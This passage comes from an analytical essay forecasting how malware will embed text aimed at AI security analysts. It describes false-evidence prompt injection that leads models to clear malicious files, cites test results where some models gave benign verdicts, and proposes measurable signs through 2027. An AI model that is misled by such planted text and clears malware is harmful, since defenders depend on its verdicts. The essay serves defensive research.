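A sandbox check is code that somebody has to write and test, while a comment takes seconds to add and can't break the program. AI tools have also reduced the work that the harder methods require. Arctic Wolf, a security company, notes that beginners who could not previously write functional malware can now produce demonstration programs with features for evading defences. All this suggests that text aimed at AI analysts should spread faster than sandbox checks did.

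Attacks on AI analysts still seem rare, judging by how few files Talos found. If the effort required were the main obstacle, there would probably be many more. Perhaps most attackers doubt that an AI analyst will decide whether their malware is detected, or find that their usual methods still work. The searches may also be missing the better attempts.

Models also change much faster than sandboxes did. In 2025, Skynet's author was still using a network adapter check from 2016, but a new model can make attack text useless within months. This weakens any forecast based on a particular success rate. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that model providers' updates make their results hard to reproduce. But even Gemini 4 was not immune to false evidence in Canale's tests.

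Another difference is that a model's answers vary. A check that detects a particular sandbox will normally detect every identical copy of it, whereas injected text works only some of the time. This can help defenders who share what they find. Suppose a file with text that succeeds 35% of the time reaches five organisations, each with its own AI analyst. If the analysts' mistakes are independent, the chance that the text misleads all five is 0.35⁵, or about 0.5%. An organisation whose analyst reaches the correct verdict could warn the others. If all five use the same model in the same way, the chance that all are misled could approach 35%.

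Finally, a sandbox report often went to a person or another program, but some AI analysts act on their own verdicts. This makes each successful attack more valuable, though it doesn't make injected text more likely to work. Capable attackers therefore have a reason to put in the extra effort that false evidence requires.

Judging by the record, there is perhaps an 85% chance that the nuisance forecast will describe most of the text that researchers capture by the end of 2027. The false-evidence forecast is more likely to describe the attacks that matter. There is perhaps a 40% chance that, by the same date, somebody will publish convincing proof that a false-evidence attack caused a deployed AI analyst to clear real malware. That chance would be higher if defenders published their records more often. Both figures are judgments, because the evidence is too thin to calculate them.

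### Signs to check by the end of 2027

Check Point's forecast needs a deadline, and three years is generous. If researchers have documented at least 100 distinct techniques, counted by aim and means, by 25 June 2028, Check Point will have been broadly right. If they have documented fewer than 30, the variety of attacks will have been much smaller than the sandbox analogy suggested.

The table lists tests that would help distinguish between the other two forecasts. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but setting them in advance makes it harder to claim success for either forecast later.

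| Measure and date | Position in December 2026 | Would favour the nuisance forecast | Would favour the false-evidence forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| New malware families that rely mainly on false evidence, as a share of those with text for AI analysts, by 31 December 2027 | About 2 of 8 published cases | Under one-third | Over half |
| Repeat of the ALIBI test on the leading models, by 30 June 2027 | Benign verdicts on 30 of 35 Windows files from Gemini 2.5 Pro; none from GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7 | Under 5% newly benign on every model | Over 20% newly benign on at least one model |
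| Share of files with misleading text that a simple text search finds, by 31 December 2027 | No published figure | Over 90% | Under half |
| Real cases in which a defender's records show that false evidence changed a verdict to benign, by 31 December 2027 | None published | None | Two or more |

The ALIBI repeat should compare each model with its own verdicts on the unmodified files, which the original study did not do for GPT and Claude. It should also use several runs per file to distinguish any effect from ordinary variation.

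The text search is the easiest test to get wrong. Talos has released CAIRN publicly, as Fetterman announced in September 2026, so other researchers can use the same filter and compare their counts with the original. But the filter looks for text openly addressed to AI systems. If researchers also use it to choose the test files, it will appear to find nearly everything, and the result will favor the nuisance forecast even if that forecast is wrong. They need files found in some other way, such as a random sample of confirmed malware whose unused text people have examined.

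A lack of published cases would be weak evidence, because few defenders keep records that would reveal a case and fewer publish them. The later behaviour of known groups may be more informative. ESET linked GuardBreaker to UAC-0099, a group whose malware is already followed by researchers. If the group's 2027 scripts no longer contain text for AI analysts, it has probably decided that the text wasn't worth including. If they contain false evidence instead of a weapons request, at least one experienced attacker has switched to the approach that Choi and colleagues' results suggest.

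A repeat of Unit 42's study would show how much malware with text aimed at AI analysts reaches real victims. It would need customer records from July 2025 onwards, a separate count of such malware, and the number of organisations each file reached.
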